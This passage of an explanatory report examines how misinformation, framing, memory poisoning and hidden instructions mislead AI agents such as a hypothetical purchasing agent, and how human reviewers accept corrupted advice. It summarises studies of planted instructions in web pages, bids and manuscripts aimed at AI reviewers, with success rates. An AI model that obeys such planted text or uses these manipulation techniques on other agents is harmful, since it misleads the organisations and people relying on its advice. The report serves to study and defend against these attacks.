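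Gong and colleagues tested several explanations. When GPT-4o-mini retried a set of database questions, it changed 17 correct answers to wrong ones if it saw the message but only 2 if it didn't, so the second attempt alone doesn't explain most of the errors. Deference to a teammate did not appear to explain them either, because relabelling the message as unverified output from a tool made no measurable difference on the set of questions large enough to test this. Having the receiver answer first and read the message afterwards also did not help.

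The conclusion in the message mattered most. Accuracy fell in all 11 combinations tested when the researchers reversed a correct conclusion and left the receiver's evidence unchanged, and it rose in all 11 when they corrected a false one. Better sending models made fewer mistakes, so they spoiled fewer answers, but their mistakes could still override a correct answer.

Misinformation also makes agents fail more often at longer jobs. Li, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave groups of agents 108 realistic tasks and planted false arguments in one agent's instructions or tools, or in a document store that all of them shared. The success rate fell from 87.5 to 67.7 percent, and the false claims became more influential from one round of conversation to the next.

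False information can spread even if no agent is compromised. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested agents that followed the rules of a debate honestly, though some had read a false passage. An agent working alone lost between 12 and 43 percentage points of accuracy after reading a relevant false passage, depending on the model and subject. Passages irrelevant to the question usually lowered its accuracy by no more than 6 points. Writing the false claim as a rumour, a hoax or propaganda had about the same effect as stating it plainly.

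In debates between three agents, the misinformed agent was no more persuasive than the others. In a disagreement, other agents were no more likely to switch to its answer than to an uninformed agent's. It had more influence mainly because it disagreed more often, which gave the others more occasions to switch.

The other agents adopted its answer more often when it spoke last (24 to 62 percent of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17 percent). In the group chats of Ju and colleagues, however, the altered agent was less influential when it always spoke last than when it spoke in random order. An organisation therefore can't assume that one speaking order is safe for every group of agents.

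### When other agents correct the error

Agents also correct each other. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, messages often helped a receiver that would otherwise have answered wrongly. On questions where the message was correct, removing it lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points. Unless the manufacturer can tell good messages from bad ones fairly reliably, cutting its agents off from each other may do more harm than leaving them connected.

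Becker and colleagues tested whether debate itself corrects errors by comparing three debating agents with three separate runs of the same model that voted without seeing each other's answers. The same number had read the false passage in both groups. When only one of the three had read it, debate was no better than the separate vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. The two agents that hadn't read the passage had protected the group by outnumbering the third, and talking to it sometimes weakened that protection.

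Debate did raise accuracy when two or all three agents had read the false passage, by up to 24 points over the separate vote, or up to 29 points when the last speaker gave the group's answer. Correct information could also spread further between agents than false information. On commonsense questions, giving one agent a true passage achieved 48 to 81 percent of the improvement from giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage caused only 25 to 28 percent of the damage from giving it to all three. The difference was smaller on factual questions, and one model showed none.

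Still, a group in which every agent had read the false passage did 16 to 45 points worse than a single agent that had not. After April, the manufacturer's agents would be in much the same position if they all used the same supplier review. If the manufacturer ran three agents instead of one, all three would vote for six weeks.

The debates used only passages that two of the three tested models had rated as misleading, so the losses are larger than an average false document would cause. But a supplier who plants a document will presumably choose a misleading one.

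In this study, appointing an agent to list the others' unsupported claims before the vote never raised accuracy, and for two of the three models it made answers to moral questions worse. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable worked better, raising accuracy by up to 18 points under voting when all three agents had read the false passage. Gong and colleagues tried a similar measure, but explicitly instructing receivers to give priority to the evidence did not stop them from adopting the other agent's error. Pointing receivers to the exact location of the error helped most, but someone has to find the error first.

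Checking can also fail because a model accepts a premise it should question. Becker and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Trivedi, who showed models a forensic examiner's conclusion about when someone had last opened a file. The conclusion depended on an unsupported claim about Windows 10's default settings. The models had the knowledge to object, but most confirmed the conclusion.

*When Disagreements Elicit Robustness* (2025) finds that groups of agents writing software together can sometimes work around conflicts between the facts they have by reaching the solution another way. Their decisions become unreliable once there are more conflicts than the group can work around.

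Li and colleagues built a correcting agent, ARGUS, that reads messages on the busiest and most suspicious connections between agents and rewrites claims it classifies as false. It raised the success rate by an average of about 7 percentage points across four models and all three ways of planting false arguments, less than half of the drop the attacks had caused. When the false arguments were in the shared document store, the gain was about 5 points. Asking the agents to re-examine their own information raised the success rate by only 1 or 2 points.

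ARGUS compares claims with what its model learned in training, and the researchers tested it on false claims that contradicted this knowledge. They acknowledge that other defences will probably be needed for information that comes from outside sources and changes over time. The foundry's delivery time is information of this kind. A model may have learned how Windows records file access, but it is unlikely to have learned how long one foundry takes to deliver castings to one pump manufacturer. To correct the six-week figure, the agent would have to find the foundry's quotation, or someone would have to phone the foundry.

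## How a recommendation can be turned by small changes

A person who wants the pump manufacturer to choose another supplier may not need to make a false statement, such as a wrong delivery time that anyone could disprove by phoning the foundry. If two bids are close, it can be enough to select which true facts the agent reads, word them favourably, or hide an instruction in the bid. A rule against forbidden actions would not stop this, because recommending a supplier is the agent's job.

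### A one-point lead

Suppose the purchasing agent scores two bids for a castings contract on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Criterion | Weight | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 40% | 80 | 85 |
| Delivery | 30% | 70 | 80 |
| Reliability | 30% | 90 | 70 |
| Weighted total | | 80 | 79 |

Supplier A's total is 0.4 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.3 × 90 = 80, so the agent recommends A. If A's reliability score falls from 90 to 85, its total falls by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points to 78.5, and the agent recommends B.

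Someone who wants to overturn a lead of *g* points by changing one score has to move that score by more than *g*/*w*, where *w* is the criterion's weight. Here that is just over 3.3 points for reliability or delivery, or just over 2.5 points for price. If A had led by ten points, its reliability score would have had to fall from 90 to below 57, and the buyer would probably have asked what had gone wrong at A.

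Someone who can edit the system prompt could change the recommendation without changing any scores. Moving four percentage points of weight from reliability to delivery puts B ahead of A, 79.4 to 79.2.

Close decisions are therefore the easiest to turn and the hardest to question afterwards. Reliability scores involve judgement, and two honest buyers could easily differ by five points. By the manufacturer's own measure, B is only one point worse than A, so nobody has much reason to investigate. But B gains the whole contract, and the manufacturer gets castings from a supplier that scored 20 points lower on reliability.

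Supplier B can't see A's scores, so it doesn't know when a contest is close. A clerk inside the firm may know, but an outsider like B can only polish every bid and hope that some contests are close enough for the polish to change the recommendation.

### Selected facts

Suppose supplier A has delivered 50 batches of castings, and 45 of them (90 percent) had no defects. Of the last 20 batches, 17 (85 percent) had no defects. A clerk who files a report on the last 20 batches gives the agent a correct figure that could lose A the contract.

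Checking the report against the delivery records would reveal no error. The clerk could also defend her choice, because recent deliveries are arguably a better guide to the next one. Somebody would notice the unfairness only by asking whether B's score covered the same period. The agent may not have enough information to raise this question, since retrieval gives it a few blocks of text and not the full delivery history.

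### Framing and repetition

*Framing* means presenting the same facts in a way that changes how someone judges them. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured its effect in money. They showed language models two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and asked them to recommend one. One description included an extra sentence, such as a recommendation from audio experts. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26 percent, to find the price at which the models chose it only half the time.

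In one comparison, the favoured product's description said that nine out of ten buyers keep it, while the other's said that one out of ten returns it. Both descriptions report the same fact, but the favourable wording was worth one of the largest price premiums in the study.

The audit covered 113,472 trials with seven models. When prices were equal, the models chose the product with added wording at least 95 percent of the time for each of six kinds of wording, so a test that only counted choices would have rated the six about the same. However, the price difference each kind could offset ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent of the product's price. On a castings contract of 100,000 euros, the most effective kind would offset a difference of 21,400 euros.

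That conversion is only an illustration. The products were otherwise equivalent, so the decision was as close as it could be, and the models had to answer with a single word. A purchasing agent would have more evidence to weigh. Buecheler and colleagues also point out that not every premium is a mistake. A claim that 10,000 customers chose a product contains information, and a sensible buyer might pay somewhat more because of it. The sentence about nine out of ten buyers is better evidence of a weakness because it adds no facts.

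Sellers can also use a model to find wording that makes an agent more likely to choose their product. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where an agent chose one of eight products. After 200 trials, they had a second model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, then repeated the trials. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

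The new description made no statistically significant difference in three quarters of the product and model combinations. The largest gain, for a phone cover, was 23.6 points. A seller who tries this once will probably gain nothing measurable, but rewriting a description takes little effort, and a supplier that bids every month can keep the versions that win.

A product's position on the page also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a typical product 4.5 percent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position did not help much. Whoever controls the order in which the manufacturer's software lists bids might therefore influence the ranking without changing a bid.

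A badge marking a product as the shop's overall pick raised its chance of selection from 10 percent to between 19.9 and 42.6 percent, depending on the model. A "sponsored" tag lowered the same 10 percent chance to about 8 or 9 percent. Not every form of promotion helped, and it is reasonable for a model to discount an advertisement.

Wording also affects which tools an agent uses. A *skill* is a set of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026), researchers offered the agent Hermes pairs of skills that did the same thing, but one skill's description had an added sentence. Hermes chose that skill in 77.6 percent of trials on average, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

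Repeating a claim across many documents can influence an agent. In SecurityWeek's *When Information Becomes the Attack Surface*, Etay Maor of Cato Networks imagines an agent that searches for a supplier and keeps finding pages that praise one company and raise doubts about its competitors. Maor gives no measurements, and his company sells security products, but the scenario is plausible. Ten web pages can all repeat one press release, just as three office papers repeated the clerk's false delivery time. Companies that try to get AI assistants to remember them as trusted sources seek a similar advantage.

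### Google DeepMind's "AI agent traps"

*AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and their Google DeepMind colleagues, places such manipulation in a wider classification. It defines an agent trap as content in a web page or other digital resource designed to misdirect or exploit an AI agent. It divides traps into six classes by what they target, and supports the classes with other researchers' studies.

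| Class | Target | Example of the evidence they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | What the agent perceives | Hidden instructions in 280 web pages changed 15–29% of summaries |
| Semantic manipulation | How it reasons | Models judged the same text differently when researchers changed the named author |
| Cognitive state | Its memory and knowledge | Attacks on agents' memories succeeded more than 80% of the time |
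| Behavioural control | Its actions | Planted instructions made five agents leak private data, with success rates above 80% |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | Fake agents pushed a group towards a wrong answer |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising it | In one reported incident, AI summaries presented ransomware commands as repair instructions |

The percentages can't be used to rank the classes, because the studies tested different agents and defined success differently. In one benchmark, for example, simple planted instructions partly diverted agents in up to 86 percent of scenarios, but far fewer attacks fully succeeded.

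Franklin wrote on X that every type of trap had documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*. The paper, however, describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical, and calls a trap that divides an instruction among several sources "currently more hypothetical". Both statements can be true only if a proof of concept can be quite preliminary.

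Semantic manipulation, which includes framing, is the class closest to the two castings bids. Much of the evidence Franklin and colleagues cite for it shows that a model's answers change with the wording, the order of the information or the name of an author. An attacker could use this weakness, but the evidence is less informative about how often someone could use it to change a real organisation's choice of supplier.

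### How much the gap between options matters

*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether close choices are easier to turn. The researchers asked models to pick the best academic paper, product or job candidate from a small group. In the main hiring test, the best candidate met all three criteria (education, experience and skills), and the others met two. The researchers then altered one weaker application and recorded how often the model still chose the best candidate.

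They repeated the hiring test on GPT-4o with a wider gap, in which the best candidate met two more criteria than the others.

| Change to a weaker application | Correct choices, gap of one criterion | Correct choices, gap of two criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to hire this candidate | 85.0% → 61.5% | 99.0% → 99.0% |
| Irrelevant text | 85.0% → 71.5% | 98.5% → 98.5% |
| Invented recommendation from an authority | 85.0% → 73.5% | 98.5% → 99.0% |
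| Invented prestigious background | 85.0% → 78.0% | 98.0% → 98.0% |
| Claim of a competing job offer | 85.0% → 84.0% | 98.5% → 98.0% |

A planted instruction lowered GPT-4o's score by 23.5 percentage points when the options were close, but had no effect when one was clearly better. An organisation that tests its agent only with obvious choices could wrongly conclude that the agent is safe. The test covers one older model and one kind of decision, but the pattern is consistent.

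Two of the changes are lies that a call to the candidate's university or former employer could expose. The irrelevant text is a bigger problem for anyone who reviews the decision later, because it contains no claim about the candidate's merits that they could check.

Models differed a great deal in what influenced them. In the shopping test, a claim of high sales lowered the accuracy of all four large models by 18.5 to 24.5 points. In the main hiring test, none of the four did worse when a weaker candidate claimed to have another offer. An invented recommendation appeared to lower Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 42 points, but that figure is somewhat doubtful because the model's accuracy varied from 56.5 to 91.0 percent between tests even on unaltered applications.

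A warning in the system prompt also helped GPT-4o. Its 20.5-point loss from the planted hiring instruction disappeared, and its loss from the invented recommendation shrank from 8.5 points to 2.

There is evidence that strong models can resist cruder manipulation. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested six strategies that businesses could use in their descriptions in a simulated market, including false authority, claims of popularity and planted instructions. GPT-4.1 largely resisted them, and so did Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it had some trouble with strongly worded instructions. Other models often sent all their payments to the manipulative business. But a model that resists these strategies may still respond to a well-chosen description. When Allouah and colleagues had a product description rewritten without invented features, the seller's average gain was largest with GPT-4.1.

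### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

In academic peer review, reviewers assess a manuscript to help an editor or conference committee decide whether to publish it. Some reviewers now use language models to write their assessments. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions for these models in their manuscripts.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examined 18 manuscripts containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers. All were on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The instructions ranged from a simple demand for a positive review to a detailed framework for the assessment. Authors often used white or microscopic text, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), so a person reading the page would be unlikely to notice it.

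One defence was that the instructions were a honeypot to catch reviewers who used AI improperly. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts* rejects this because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. Someone who only wanted to catch careless reviewers could have asked for an unusual word in the review instead of praise. Motives probably still varied, and some authors may have copied the idea without much thought.

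A Google Scholar search on 7 July found no such instructions in published, peer-reviewed papers. This is only weak reassurance because an author can delete the text after the review. The 18 manuscripts are evidence of attempts, which could work only if a reviewer gave the manuscript to a model.

Controlled tests have since shown that the method can work. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* summarises experiments in which hidden instructions led several AI review systems to give higher scores and report fewer weaknesses. The effect depends on the model. When Tang and colleagues added an instruction to a weaker paper, three of the four large models chose the better paper less often, by 6 to 14 points, while DeepSeek-R1 chose it slightly more often.

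*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports that most conferences have banned hidden instructions and reject a paper without review if they find any. Conferences are also using more AI. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence tried out AI-generated reviews in its official process.

#### Better reviews for the same evidence

Yang and colleagues then showed how much authors can improve a paper's AI review without breaking the rules. An AI agent rewrote parts of a paper such as the abstract, introduction and discussion, but could not change the data, equations, proofs or results. For up to eight rounds, it submitted the paper to an AI reviewer, used the criticism to plan the next version, and kept only changes that improved the review.

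The average score rose by 1.21 points out of ten across three reviewing models, and 75.1 percent of papers gained at least one point. Claude Sonnet 4 was the easiest to influence, with an average gain of 1.47 points, and GPT-5-mini was the hardest, with 0.91.

One paper's review score rose from 3 to 6 after a rewrite that kept the same two datasets and results. The reviewer had first criticised the paper for using only two datasets. The rewrite called them "complementary data regimes", and the reviewer then repeated that phrase as a strength. A supplier with only two customers could try something similar by saying that they represent two different industries.

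Highlighting strengths was safer for the attacker than answering criticism. The reviewers' view of a paper's strengths improved in 86.1 percent of rounds, but their criticism became harsher in 31.6 percent. The score sometimes rose anyway, because new praise outweighed the harsher criticism.

Some of the gain probably came from ordinary improvements. On a smaller set of papers, an agent that revised repeatedly without trying to manipulate the reviewer achieved more than half of the gain with both models tested. Clearer writing may deserve a slightly higher score, and Yang and colleagues accept that reviewers may reward it, but they object to authors being able to raise the apparent scientific value of unchanged evidence. A conference would struggle to enforce that distinction, because an honest author and a manipulative one might make the same edit.

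The scores of papers with concrete gaps in their experiments, such as tests on a single dataset, usually stopped rising at around 5.0 to 5.5. The researchers left out very weak and very strong papers, so their results apply to the middle group, where one extra point is most likely to change the decision.

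## Why people and procedures accept corrupted advice

Corrupted advice on a decision does harm only when a person accepts it or a procedure lets it through. An editor can disregard an AI review, and the buyer at the pump manufacturer can reject the foundry that the agent recommends. But in medical experiments, people with years of training often accepted wrong advice from a machine. The way organisations work probably also makes acceptance more likely, though there is much less evidence for that.

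### Automation bias

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output with too little checking, is much older than language models. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites later studies in medicine, the armed forces, personnel selection, national security and public administration. Technical, psychological and social causes can all contribute and affect each other, so removing one may not help much.

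Accepting advice without checking it can be reasonable. If the purchasing agent has ranked gasket suppliers well for a year and a mistake would cost 50 euros, a buyer who checks every ranking is wasting her time. Her trust is biased only to the extent that it exceeds what the agent's record and the stakes justify. But an attacker can exploit reasonable trust too, because the agent's good record dates from before the attack.

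Dratsch and colleagues showed how much difference a short run of good advice can make. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls their study the clearest experimental estimate of the bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product, making the first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

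Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. A supplier could use the same method on the pump manufacturer by sending accurate quotations for a year before the false one.

### Doctors with flawed advice from ChatGPT

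Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors who had studied the weaknesses of language models would still accept bad advice from one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial, which ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

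Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, use other medical resources, or rely on their own judgement. Half of the doctors received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor.

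The doctors had to name possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and the next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which doctors had received the errors.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
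| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they don't equal the simple gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points.

These figures probably understate how much a wrong recommendation lowers doctors' scores, because they average over all six cases and only three contained errors. If the other three were unaffected, the adjusted drop in the cases with errors was about 28 points for overall reasoning. Only about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service, so some doctors never saw the errors.

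The trial shows that 20 hours of training were not enough, but it was small and had no group of untrained doctors, so it can't show that training is useless. It also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether advice that was wrong half the time was worse than no advice.

#### A traffic light for each case

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with 72 physicians, tested a warning signal. This time both groups received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families.

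Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or barely noticeable. The same doctors saw both signals, so the trial can't show whether the traffic light or the benchmark figure helped more.

A similar traffic light would help the pump manufacturer less, because models learn a lot about medicine in training but little about individual foundries. If the rating models read the same false delivery record as the purchasing agent, they will probably agree with the agent and turn the light green.

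#### Three ways of presenting a diagnosis

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of the advice matters. The participants were 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each received 20 real cases, with scans and a short description, and wrote the diagnoses in their own words. One group worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4, including errors it had made itself, in one of three forms.

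| Form of advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis, explained step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong. Radiologists counted as following a diagnosis if their own answer matched it, so those counted include some who would have made the same mistake unaided.

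Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities looks complete and discourages doctors from considering a sixth. A buyer with a shortlist of four foundries could likewise fail to consider a fifth. The researchers think step-by-step explanations helped because radiologists could check the reasoning and, if it was wrong, reject the advice.

The comparison has weaknesses. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each form of advice, so the percentages in the last column come from different cases. The step-by-step version was also wrong in only four of the 20 cases. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was entirely right or entirely wrong in all three forms, the step-by-step version no longer had a significant advantage. They point out that this also excluded the cases where the form could matter most.

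*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses helped less-experienced doctors, but they helped much less when the lists were biased, and further step-by-step reasoning did not restore the benefit.

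Explanations are also a weaker safeguard against planted information than against reasoning errors. If the purchasing agent reads in a falsified record that the foundry needs six weeks, it can correctly explain why six weeks is too long. The buyer could check every step of the explanation and find no mistake, because the false number was in the record before the agent started reasoning.

### How far the medical results carry over

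The tendency almost certainly exists outside medicine, since researchers have studied it in several other fields. The percentages are unlikely to be the same elsewhere, and a buyer differs from a doctor in ways that could make the tendency stronger or weaker.

A doctor can notice a wrong diagnosis because it conflicts with what she learned in medical school, but a buyer doesn't learn in training whether a particular foundry needs three weeks or six. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI when they find its output harder to check independently, which suggests that buyers might accept more wrong advice than the doctors did.

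However, the buyer can phone the foundry and may have days to decide on a large contract, while the doctors in Pakistan had about 12 minutes per case. A mistake will also cost her firm money, whereas no patient suffered if a doctor misjudged a written case.

Some people trust machines too little, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. Medical Economics reports that roughly three quarters of studies on the subject have found it, most strongly among highly trained experts. An experienced buyer who ignores all of the agent's advice can't be misled by it, but then the manufacturer gains nothing from having the agent.

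### What organisations add

The trials tested individuals on one case at a time. In an organisation, a decision passes through several people and procedures, and at least six features of that process can help corrupted advice get through. Two of them have some experimental support, while the rest are supported mostly by argument.

Feedback often comes late or not at all. A doctor may learn within days that a treatment has failed, but the manufacturer learns only about the suppliers it chose. If one of them does badly, the buyer may blame the supplier or the market before she suspects the agent's memory. This argument is based on how purchasing works, and the medical trials did not test it by varying feedback.

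Many decisions also have *no known right answer*. Qazi and colleagues could measure the effect of bad advice because they knew the correct diagnoses. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to establish what an unbiased person would have decided in many decisions under human oversight. A buyer who distrusts the agent's choice of foundry would have the same difficulty. The finding that people defer more when checking is harder supports part of this argument, although it comes from medicine.

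When one agent advises many people, a single false note in its memory can influence all of them. If ten buyers each kept their own notes, a supplier would have to deceive them one at a time, and a buyer with accurate notes might correct a colleague. This follows from simple arithmetic and is not a measured effect. Dash and colleagues' study of memory poisoning excluded memory shared by several users, so its rates don't measure how such a note spreads through a purchasing department.

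Ju and colleagues found that false answers from a group chat could mislead agents that later searched the stored conversations. People have a related weakness. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before making up their own minds. Similarly, a manager who starts reading a purchasing file at the agent's summary sees the agent's view before the bids. Whether this effect grows as a summary passes from one department to another is unknown.

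*Time pressure* is a plausible cause, but it was not tested in the doctors' trials because every doctor had the same 75 minutes. The registry entry for Qazi and colleagues' first trial lists time constraints, fatigue and financial incentives as factors that can worsen automation bias. At the manufacturer, the agent's main advantage is that it saves the buyer time. A manager who sees this may give her more contracts, which would leave her less time to check each one.

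Responsibility can also become so divided that nobody checks the facts. The buyer may assume that whoever maintains the supplier records has verified the delivery times. The finance manager who approves the contract may assume that the buyer did. The agent's developers may have accepted some risk of error because they knew two people would review each recommendation. The registry entry also lists this diffusion of responsibility among its suspected causes, but the trial couldn't test it because the doctors worked alone.

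Formal procedures can make this worse. Suppose the manufacturer requires three quotations, a written comparison and two signatures for a large contract. A ranking with a false delivery time can meet every requirement. Rules like these catch a missing quotation or a buyer who favours a friend, but they seldom require anyone to check the facts in the comparison. The completed file may even look more trustworthy than the agent's original answer.

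### An estimate of exposure

A rough calculation shows how these factors combine. The expected number of corrupted decisions is

write rate × later-effect rate × relevant decisions × acceptance rate

Suppose a supplier tries once to plant a false delivery time in the purchasing agent's memory, and the manufacturer then makes 60 decisions for which that delivery time is relevant. Suppose also that buyers accept half of the advice the false note influences. The 60 decisions and the 50 percent acceptance rate are assumptions. Dash and colleagues measured the other two rates for plausible false facts.

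| | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Write rate | 64.50% | 8.33% |
| Later-effect rate | 42.12% | 5.93% |
| Relevant decisions | 60 | 60 |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% |
| Expected corrupted decisions | about 8 | about 0.15 |
| Expected number if the agent saves the note | about 13 | about 2 |

For Hermes, the calculation is 0.6450 × 0.4212 × 60 × 0.5 = 8.15. For OpenClaw, it is 0.0833 × 0.0593 × 60 × 0.5 = 0.148.

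The averages combine attempts that get into memory with attempts that don't. Hermes fails to save the note about 35 percent of the time, which affects no decisions. When it saves the note, the manufacturer can expect about 13 corrupted decisions. OpenClaw's average is only 0.15, but a supplier who succeeds there would still corrupt nearly two decisions, and can try again with the next quotation.

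#### What the estimate assumes

The estimate assumes that nobody would find and delete the note, and that all 60 decisions would have the same later-effect rate that Dash and colleagues measured in a single later session. The estimate is probably too pessimistic for an agent with varied work, because the share of affected tasks usually fell over time in *MemoryDojo*'s mixed series.

Multiplying the rates also assumes that they are independent, meaning that people are equally likely to notice a false note whether or not it influences the agent. That may be wrong, since a delivery time of six weeks is plausible to both the agent and the buyer, whereas six months might make both suspicious. If the notes that work best on agents are also the most believable to people, the true acceptance rate for those notes would be above average.

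The 60 decisions may also depend on each other, which would change the likely outcomes for the manufacturer but not the expected number of corrupted decisions. If the decisions are independent once the note is in memory, the chance of at least one corrupted decision is about 65 percent with Hermes and 7 percent with OpenClaw. If one buyer handles all 60 and always or never accepts the agent's advice, a note saved in Hermes would lead to either about 25 corrupted decisions or none.

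A "corrupted decision" here is one in which a person accepts advice that the false note influenced, even if the buyer would have made the same decision without it. A false delivery time changes the choice of supplier mainly when the bids are close, so the number of contracts that go to the wrong foundry would be smaller than the number of corrupted decisions.

#### How much the answer can vary

The estimate for Hermes depends heavily on the acceptance rate. When GPT-4 gave radiologists a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation, they followed it in 30 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the form of the advice. Using those rates instead of 50 percent gives a range of about 5 to 13 decisions. The radiologists' rates are only a rough substitute, but they were measured in people who had received wrong advice.

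The agent's rates vary even more. *ZoneClaw* (2026) tested OpenClaw-style agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four persistent memory attacks, two of which corrupted the record of where information came from (its provenance). The agent saved the planted content every time, and the attacks then succeeded in 53 to 100 percent of trials. Those rates would give 16 to 30 corrupted decisions out of 60, compared with 0.15 for OpenClaw in Dash and colleagues' tests. The attacks were different, and *ZoneClaw* reports only 15 trials per setting, so the results don't prove that OpenClaw has become more vulnerable. They do show that OpenClaw users can't safely rely on the lower figure.

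Newer software may also be safer. *MemSecBench* (2026) used a July 2026 version of Hermes that removes recognised threat patterns from saved memory before showing it to the model. This could stop a note with an obvious malicious instruction, but probably not one with a false delivery time.

The formula is more useful for comparing remedies, since results this far apart can't predict how many decisions a particular firm will get wrong. Halving any one of the four factors halves the estimate, so a manufacturer that can't stop its agent from saving false notes could still reduce the harm by making buyers check more of the agent's advice.

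### Corruptible people and watchful reviewers

People can be corrupted too. A supplier might bribe a purchasing manager, or take him to enough dinners that he sincerely comes to prefer its castings. In some ways he is harder to investigate than an agent, because nobody can read his memory or give him the same bids again with one document removed to see whether his ranking changes. Comparing an agent with a perfectly honest human adviser therefore makes the agent look worse than it is.

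Even so, bribing a manager is riskier for a supplier than sending an agent a false document. The supplier has to find someone willing, and anyone he approaches may report the offer. An agent reads whatever arrives, and a failed attempt may go unnoticed. A shared agent can also influence the whole department, whereas a manager can usually influence only the contracts he handles. The medical trials compare good AI advice with bad AI advice, not a compromised agent with a corrupt colleague, so they can't show which is more dangerous overall.

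Reviewers catch some of the errors. Radiologists rejected about 70 percent of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when the model gave a single diagnosis, with or without a step-by-step explanation. If buyers rejected false delivery times at the same rate, human review would stop most of the damage.

A reviewer mainly catches errors that conflict with something she knows or has time to look up, and an attacker can choose errors that don't. Even when errors are accidental, review may add less than managers expect. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. The doctors may have corrected some of the AI's mistakes but also overruled some of its right answers.

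Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Germany, warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all. He says reviewers don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because they can't always tell how a model reached its result.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to refer explicitly to a cognitive bias. The article covers *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment.

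The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put them on the market to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely on its output automatically or too much, particularly when it provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

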